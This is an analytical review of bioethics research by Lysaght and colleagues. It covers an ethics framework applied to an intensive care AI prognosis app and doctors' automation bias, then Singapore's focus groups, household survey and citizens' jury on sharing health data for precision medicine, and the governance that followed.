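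A better defence would distinguish how a tool works from the reasons for a particular recommendation. An X-ray machine produces an image for the doctor to interpret, while the intensive care app produces the interpretation itself. Knowing that the app is right nine times in ten does not help a doctor judge whether it is right about this patient, but a list of the factors behind the score might show that the app had missed something, such as a drug that was temporarily making the patient look worse. So there is a reason to want explanations from the app that does not apply to the X-ray machine.

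But that reason supports a weaker rule than the one in the paper. If a system predicts survival clearly better than doctors do, but nobody can follow its logic, some patients will die or suffer longer if doctors are banned from relying on it. Whether explanations are worth that harm depends on how often they help doctors catch errors, which is a question for experiments. Lysaght and colleagues call for research on the app's accuracy and on how doctors use it with patients before any hospital adopts it, and that research could also test how often explanations help.

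### A framework without a ranking

Two hospitals could follow all six steps, agree on every fact and still reach opposite decisions about the app because one gave more weight to public benefit and the other to justice. Both would have used the framework correctly, which raises the question of what guidance it gave them.

Xafis and colleagues anticipate the complaint. Theories that do rank values, such as utilitarianism or libertarianism, can give definite answers, but people disagree about the theories. A hospital committee is more likely to agree on values that many theories share. The steps make it harder to overlook a consideration, and critics can examine the written reasons. Xafis and colleagues also say that a framework cannot replace wisdom and that the answer it helps people reach may need further thought.

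This is a good defence of the framework as a way to conduct a discussion. It doesn't support their stronger statement that the process results in "robustly justified conclusions", because a committee can list every value and record its reasons but still weigh the values badly. The AI paper is more useful where it goes beyond the framework and sets priorities. Its rules that savings come second and that greater risks require greater benefits would settle some disputes.

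A more recent critic presses a similar point. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, calls the proposal "very interesting" but finds two weaknesses. It treats moral decisions as a rational sequence, although psychologists have found that people often judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. And it lacks a solid philosophical foundation. (Lozano describes the method as "discursive balancing" in four steps. The framework has deliberative balancing in six, but the intensive care case does run under four headings.)

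The first criticism is only partly fair. A decision-making procedure doesn't have to describe how people naturally think, just as the rules of evidence don't have to describe how jurors think. It might even correct for intuition, and decision-makers are supposed to examine their own interests in the fifth step. But if Lozano is right about the psychology, a committee could also use the steps to justify a decision it had already made.

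Xafis and colleagues deliberately did not give the framework a foundation. Lozano would supply one from discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal discussion. That standard is hard to meet in intensive care, where the people most affected are often unconscious, but it exposes a gap in the 2019 case. The framework includes engagement, which means letting stakeholders influence a project, but Lysaght and colleagues do not select it for the app. Patients and families learn that the hospital is using the software but have no part in deciding whether it should.

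### Reliance on AI since 2019

Lysaght and colleagues write of the intensive care app that there was "currently no evidence" that doctors would defer to such systems and disregard their own judgement. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, by their own account, most of these systems were still at the research stage, and doctors had had little opportunity to become over-reliant on them. They took the risk seriously enough to recommend training against it.

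They also thought deference especially unlikely at the end of life, because those decisions involve moral considerations that software cannot assess. It seems at least as plausible that deference is especially likely there. They describe the same decisions as subjective and ethically demanding, and list reassurance among the app's benefits. A doctor who badly wants reassurance has a strong motive to accept the score. As a simple precaution, doctors could record their own prognosis before seeing the app's, since agreement means little if the app's prognosis has shaped the doctor's.

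By 2026 this worry had a standard name, automation bias, meaning the tendency to accept a machine's judgement as superior by default. Lozano, drawing on a literature review by Franziska Poszler and Benjamin Lange, treats it as the major risk of decision support. Poszler and Lange also warn of moral deskilling, in which people who hand over ethical decisions lose practice in making them. These are reasons to expect over-reliance, but they do not measure how often doctors defer to a wrong recommendation, which probably varies a good deal with the task and the design of the software.

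The rule that a professional must make the final decision may also be hard to keep as the software improves. Suppose a health service let an AI system prescribe creams for a mild skin complaint, with a physician approving every prescription at first and later checking only a sample. Most patients would then be treated without a doctor making the final decision.

Such a scheme would not refute the 2019 position, because Lysaght and colleagues limited their rule to "this present time", and a mistake with a skin cream is usually far less serious than one in intensive care. The scheme would, however, complicate their account of accountability, which assigns responsibility to the professional caring for the patient. If a prescription outside the sample caused harm, it is not obvious who that professional would be. Lysaght's former colleagues in Singapore have taken up the general question. The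 NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics lists among its publications a 2024 article on spinal imaging, with a title about when we can "Kick (Some) Humans 'Out of the Loop'".

### From framework to code

Lysaght's own later work with the framework has dealt more with the data behind digital health tools than with the decisions those tools make. For *An ethical code for collecting, using and transferring sensitive health data*, Lysaght, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people in Singapore to turn the sixteen values into practical rules for researchers. The panel included patient advocates, researchers, regulators, data custodians, clinicians and industry partners. They gave interviews, rated draft statements in a survey and then met in October 2022 to debate and vote.

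The panel kept fourteen values. It renamed justice "Fairness and Equality" and folded reasonableness into trustworthiness. It also dropped privacy as a separate value, reasoning that autonomy and harm minimisation already covered it. Lysaght and colleagues consider this consistent with local attitudes because earlier research suggested that Singaporeans care more about fairness and accountable governance than about privacy for its own sake.

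The makeup of the final meeting is a reason for caution. Eight of the twenty panellists who attended were researchers, whose conduct the code would govern. Only one of the five patient advocates who had given interviews came. Lysaght and colleagues acknowledge this, call the loss regrettable and suggest that a weekday meeting may have clashed with people's jobs.

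## Asking the Singapore public about sharing health data

Precision medicine uses a patient's genes, medical history, behaviour and environment to choose treatment. Researchers need shared data because the groups of patients they look for are small. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a gene variant that makes a certain drug dangerous. A database of 10,000 people will contain about ten carriers, probably too few to tell a real effect from chance, while a database of 100,000 will contain about a hundred. Researchers also have to link each genome to a medical record to see what happened to the carriers. Existing collections consist mostly of European genomes, so findings from them may not apply well to Asian patients.

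Singapore launched a ten-year National Precision Medicine programme in 2020. Like most such programmes, it relies on broad consent, so it needs a social licence for uses that participants never specifically approved. *To Share or Not to Share?* (2022), a feature by PRECISE, which runs the programme, describes how England's health service proposed a central database of medical records in 2013 and abandoned it three years later after heavy criticism. In Singapore, intruders had also reached about 1.6 million patient records at SingHealth, one of the three public healthcare groups, and a leak had exposed more than 14,000 names from the national HIV registry.

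Between 2018 and 2021, Lysaght and her colleagues worked with the Ministry of Health to study what kinds of health data sharing the Singapore public would accept. Her main collaborators were Angela Ballantyne, a bioethicist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, and Owen Schaefer and Vicki Xafis at NUS. Ainsley Newson of Sydney Health Ethics also co-wrote the first study.

### Focus groups

*Who is watching the watchdog?* (Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2020) reports on seven focus groups with 62 citizens and permanent residents. A market research firm recruited them online and ran the groups between May and July 2019. Five groups were in English, one in Mandarin and one in Malay. Participants first watched videos explaining that researchers would see only de-identified data, with names and similar details removed, but that someone could use a code to trace a person if necessary.

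Participants raised the two breaches themselves and accepted that no system is completely secure. They worried more about leaks of conditions like HIV or mental illness than of ones like high cholesterol. Most were comfortable with university and hospital researchers using de-identified data, in Singapore or abroad, if patients were likely to benefit. They were divided over sharing data with drug companies. Some pointed out that these companies develop new medicines, while one feared that a firm would use Singaporean data to build a diagnostic kit and sell it without any benefit to Singapore. Participants were strongly reluctant to share data with insurers, who might refuse cover or raise prices.

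Participants trusted government agencies to keep data safe, and often named the Ministry of Health, although some recognised that it had been responsible for data in the earlier breaches. But they were uneasy about what the government might do with the data. The person who asked the question in the paper's title suggested an international body, perhaps the United Nations or Interpol. The facilitator did not explore why participants were uneasy.

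The opening videos described both the risk of a breach and two cases in which patients might benefit, so Lysaght and colleagues are too generous when they emphasise that participants weighed risks against benefits without prompting. Nearly half the participants had university degrees, compared with about a third of residents. Even so, they kept slipping back into talking about identifiable data, which makes it hard to know exactly what they were agreeing to.

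### The household survey

Focus groups can bring out people's reasons but cannot show how common a view is, so Lysaght, Ballantyne and colleagues surveyed 1,000 citizens and permanent residents in their homes for *Trust and Trade-Offs in Sharing Data for Precision Medicine* (2021). When asked directly, 64 per cent were willing to share de-identified data for research that an ethics board had approved, without consenting to each study. Of the 36 per cent who were not, three in five wanted control of their data at all times.

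The main part of the survey was a conjoint analysis, a method that infers what people value from the choices they make. Respondents repeatedly chose between three data-sharing arrangements, which differed in who would use the data, for what purpose, how sensitive the data were and what consent people would give. Software then estimated a score for each option within these four features. An arrangement's total score is the sum of the scores for its four options, and most people are willing to share if the total passes a threshold. A feature's importance is conventionally the gap between the scores of its best and worst options, as a percentage of the sum of the gaps for all four features. The importance of the user was 39.5 per cent, the purpose 28.5, the sensitivity 19.5 and consent 12.6.

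The model also predicted what share of people would accept a given arrangement for de-identified data. Each range in the table covers different kinds of consent and data.

| User | Health research | Improving the quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | 76–88% | 62–76% |
| Hospitals | 71–85% | 52–74% |
| Universities and research institutes | 48–66% | 33–51% |
| Drug and biotechnology companies | 31–49% | 20–35% |
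| Private insurers | 14–27% | 9–18% |

Most people rejected purely commercial use by anyone, even the government. Lysaght and colleagues conclude that there is broad support for sharing data with public institutions for research and for improving care. The figures support this conclusion for government agencies and hospitals, but at best a bare majority supported sharing data with universities to improve care.

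The survey's best-known result is the low score for consent. It shows that respondents cared more about who gets the data than about which form of consent they give, not that they would do without consent. They could choose between consent to every study, consent to some studies and a single consent to all of them, but no option let researchers use the data without any consent. The options for users ranged more widely, from government agencies to private insurers, and a wider range tends to make a feature look more important. The form of consent still mattered somewhat, since one-time consent, the model on which the national programme relies, was significantly less acceptable in every scenario.

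The interviews took seven minutes on average, so the answers are closer to first reactions than to settled opinions. Lysaght and colleagues estimate that between 32 and 43 per cent of eligible households took part. They suggest that Singapore's handling of the pandemic may have raised trust in government at the time.

### The citizens' jury

Private companies were the most contentious users, but they are also likely to develop many of the treatments expected from precision medicine. Ballantyne, Lysaght and colleagues therefore asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, a national programme could share data with private industry for research and development.

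*A citizens jury in Singapore to explore public views* (2022), the researchers' own summary in Big Data & Society, reports that 19 jurors met over four days between December 2020 and April 2021 and questioned experts from universities and industry. The jurors agreed to sharing health data with drug, biotechnology and technology companies, but not with life or health insurers. The benefits that persuaded them included new treatments, especially for Asian populations, and a stronger research sector. They feared unfair profits, discrimination, and misuse by companies beyond the reach of Singapore's law.

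The jurors assumed that the data would be de-identified, that people would choose to join and could leave at any time, and that they would get an explanation they could understand, preferably from a person. They set nine conditions. Sharing had to benefit Singaporeans, and a committee of government agencies and community representatives had to approve it, taking into account effects such as the future price of medicines. Companies would need accreditation and enforceable contracts, and those that broke the terms could face fines, criminal charges and the loss of access. The public agency that released the data would also be answerable for misuse. The public should be able to learn which companies had used the data, why, what they had found and whether there had been a breach. More sensitive data needed tighter limits, and insurers should get no data until a law prevented genetic discrimination.

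All 15 jurors present on the final day endorsed all nine conditions. Four of the original 19 were absent, and the group was too small to show what proportion of Singaporeans would agree. The project's advisory panel included the Ministry of Health and others involved in the national programme. Their involvement probably made the conditions more practical, but it gave people with an interest in data sharing some influence over the process.

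### Agreement and disagreement

The clearest result is the opposition to sharing health data with insurers. It appeared in open discussion, when people were questioned at their doors, and after participants had heard four days of evidence, so it is unlikely to result from any one method.

The results for drug companies are harder to interpret. Fewer than half of the survey respondents would have let them use the data even for health research, whereas the jury unanimously agreed to it. Evidence and discussion may have changed the jurors' minds, but the jurors could also attach conditions, which the survey respondents could not. Someone who refuses a drug company in a survey might agree if the company faced criminal charges for misuse. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the jury's conditions to a new survey sample. In an Australian study, *Sharing administrative health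 data with private industry*, two juries considered a similar question, and all but one juror gave conditional support. This could be because informed people tend to reach this view, or because juries invite people to set terms.

The studies differ less on consent than they first appear to. Many people in the focus groups expected researchers to ask them before sharing data, while others were content to trust the institution that held it. The jury treated the choice to join as settled and moved on to who should have access. Most people seem to want a real choice at the start and the option to withdraw later. Roughly a fifth of the whole survey sample went beyond this and insisted on constant control.

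The studies also support different kinds of oversight. Some focus group participants wanted an outside body to check the government. The committee the jury proposed would consist largely of government agencies, and its suggested members included the Economic Development Board, whose job is to attract investment. Such a committee could supervise companies but is poorly suited to overseeing the government. The survey does not show which arrangement the public prefers, because oversight was not among the four features it tested.

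### What the programme adopted

The team presented a policy brief to PRECISE's oversight board in July 2021. The National University of Singapore's *Bioethical considerations for Precision Health Research, Singapore and trustworthy data governance* reports that people would accept less individual control than research usually gives them, provided they could withdraw, the data were secure and trusted authorities independently oversaw the work. In an interview for PRECISE's *Exploring the Ethics of Precision Medicine Research* (2022), Lysaght called the results "still fairly broad" and said they revealed little about which kinds of research would make people uncomfortable.

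She and Schaefer began a follow-on project that September, with S$310,000 from PRECISE. They already held a grant of S$847,250, which the National University of Singapore describes as partly for developing governance practices for a group of health technology researchers. With the PRECISE grant, the programme was paying for research into its own acceptability, and the 2021 survey had already listed PRECISE among its authors' affiliations. The team did publish awkward results, such as the lower acceptance of one-time consent, but readers should still look at the figures as well as the conclusions.

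In 2022 Singapore launched TRUST, a platform on which approved researchers can analyse linked health and administrative data but not download it. *Unlocking the potential of Asian genomic data* notes that international projects typically need a lead researcher based in Singapore. Marthe Smedinga, a research fellow at NUS, writes that the programme built the public's views into its policy. The table compares some of the advice with what Smedinga reports in *Public attitudes for genomic policy brief* and with later sources.

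| Advice from the public studies | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Independent oversight of access | Partly adopted: a body led by the Ministry of Health reviews requests |
| Openness about who uses the data and why | Partly adopted: the platform's website describes projects that have used it |
| No sharing with insurers before a law against genetic discrimination | Law proposed in 2026 but not yet passed |
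| Accreditation of companies and penalties for misuse | Advised; not among the changes Smedinga lists |

It is unclear how much of this the research caused. Most national data platforms have a committee that decides who gets access, so Singapore might have set one up anyway. Even if a body led by the Ministry of Health supervises outside researchers well, it does not fully resolve the focus groups' question about the watchdog.

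The ban on downloads looks more valuable since April 2026, when de-identified data from UK Biobank, a large research database, appeared for sale on commercial websites overseas. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this case that oversight has to continue after a committee has approved access. The jury's conditions on contracts and penalties would provide some of that oversight.

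The proposed law on insurers would replace a voluntary moratorium. Singapore's Ministry of Health's *Public Consultation on Proposed Bill to Protect Genetic Information* (2026) invited comments in August and September. The newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* (2026), in *政府拟立法保护基因资料*, reported that the Bill should reach Parliament in 2027. It would stop insurers and employers from requiring genetic tests or using the results, even results that a person volunteers. Insurers could still ask for results on policies above a certain value. Family history would remain unprotected, so an insurer could learn that an applicant's mother and aunt had breast cancer and infer much of what a genetic test would show. The Bill might satisfy the jury's condition without changing most people's minds, since the survey suggests that few want insurers to have the data at all.

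### The 2026 recommendations and a later check

In *Trustworthy Governance of Genomic and Health-Related Data* (May 2026), Ballantyne, Schaefer and colleagues combine the team's evidence with ethical argument. They recommend building governance around public benefit, fairness, accountability and transparency. They call consent "important but insufficient", because people may withdraw their support if the other values are missing. They also report that whether consent was specific or broad had little effect on the social licence.

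The jury's conditions show what these recommended priorities could mean in practice: a test of benefit to Singaporeans, attention to the price of medicines, penalties for misuse and public reports. The conclusion about consent is limited by the narrow set of options in the survey. Much of the evidence is also old. The University of Otago's *Trustworthy Governance of Health and Genomic Data* (2021), a notice for a seminar on the same three studies, already mentioned four ethical values a year before TRUST opened.

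*A survey of public attitudes toward secondary research governance oversight* (Toh, Smedinga and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 453 members of an online panel, questioned in late 2024. Under TRUST's rules, a committee reviews every request, and the Ministry of Health also reviews requests for sensitive or rare-disease data. Each respondent considered two of four imaginary projects and said whether the ministry should review them too, which would add a delay of two to five weeks. Between 80 and 89 per cent said yes, depending on the project. Support for the ministry's review was highest when an overseas company was developing breast cancer software and lowest when the Ministry of Education wanted to predict school results from genes.

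The education project also drew the strongest moral objections, and some respondents thought it should not happen at all, so those who voted for review did not necessarily support the research. Toh and colleagues go too far in inferring that the social licence depends on fair procedure rather than efficiency, because nobody told respondents what the review would cost or whether patients might wait longer for treatment. Lysaght was not an author, but Toh and Schaefer had both worked on the 2021 survey, so this check comes from a partly overlapping team. It supports the demand for accountability and suggests that people like one ministry checking another, though respondents did not vote on who should check the Ministry of Health.

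### Whether the results travel

Singaporeans' trust in their government is the main obstacle to applying these results elsewhere. In many countries people trust doctors and university researchers with their data more than officials, but respondents to the 2021 survey trusted the Ministry of Health most. The 2020 paper connects this trust to decades of "soft authoritarian" rule by one party, which provided prosperity and security in exchange for restricted liberties. In slides for a talk, Lysaght (2022) quotes a clinician who joked that Singaporeans were "just not so paranoid" because they were used to such a government. The trust scores are harder to interpret in this setting, since some people may be resigned to official access or reluctant to criticise the government to an interviewer.

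The team has not been consistent about culture. The 2021 survey paper warned that there was little evidence that Asians care less about individual consent, and Lysaght told PRECISE a year later that she was reluctant to generalise about a region of three billion people. Yet the 2026 paper suggests that its lower emphasis on consent may be especially useful in "non-Western settings" where collective values come first. The earlier caution seems wiser. In South Korea, *Conditional trust as a driver of public engagement* found that people were more careful about consenting to research with their biological data than about giving personal details to a delivery company. It recommends asking for consent again in some cases, such as commercial use.

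The conditions Singaporeans set for sharing health data would probably apply in other countries more readily than their trust in the health ministry would. The Australian jurors also wanted public benefit, accountability and secure storage, and British participants in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* wanted benefits for patients and strict control of access. A country where people distrust the health ministry could adopt similar rules but would need a different body to enforce them.

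Singapore's own programme now has more than 100,000 participants, which PRECISE attributes to their trust in *Nature Genetics* (2026). The programme aims to make whole-genome sequences part of the health records of 10 per cent of the population by 2031, according to *Translating genomic data into healthcare practice* (2026), a review that Lysaght wrote with Seow, Mina and others. Enough people are willing to join, but volunteers are likely to be more trusting than those who stay away. Lysaght has since studied local differences in Australia. *The Australian LINEAGE Study*, which she wrote with Newson, Ankeny and others, introduces a study of how to fit international guidance on genomic data to Australian rules and to the concerns of under-represented groups.
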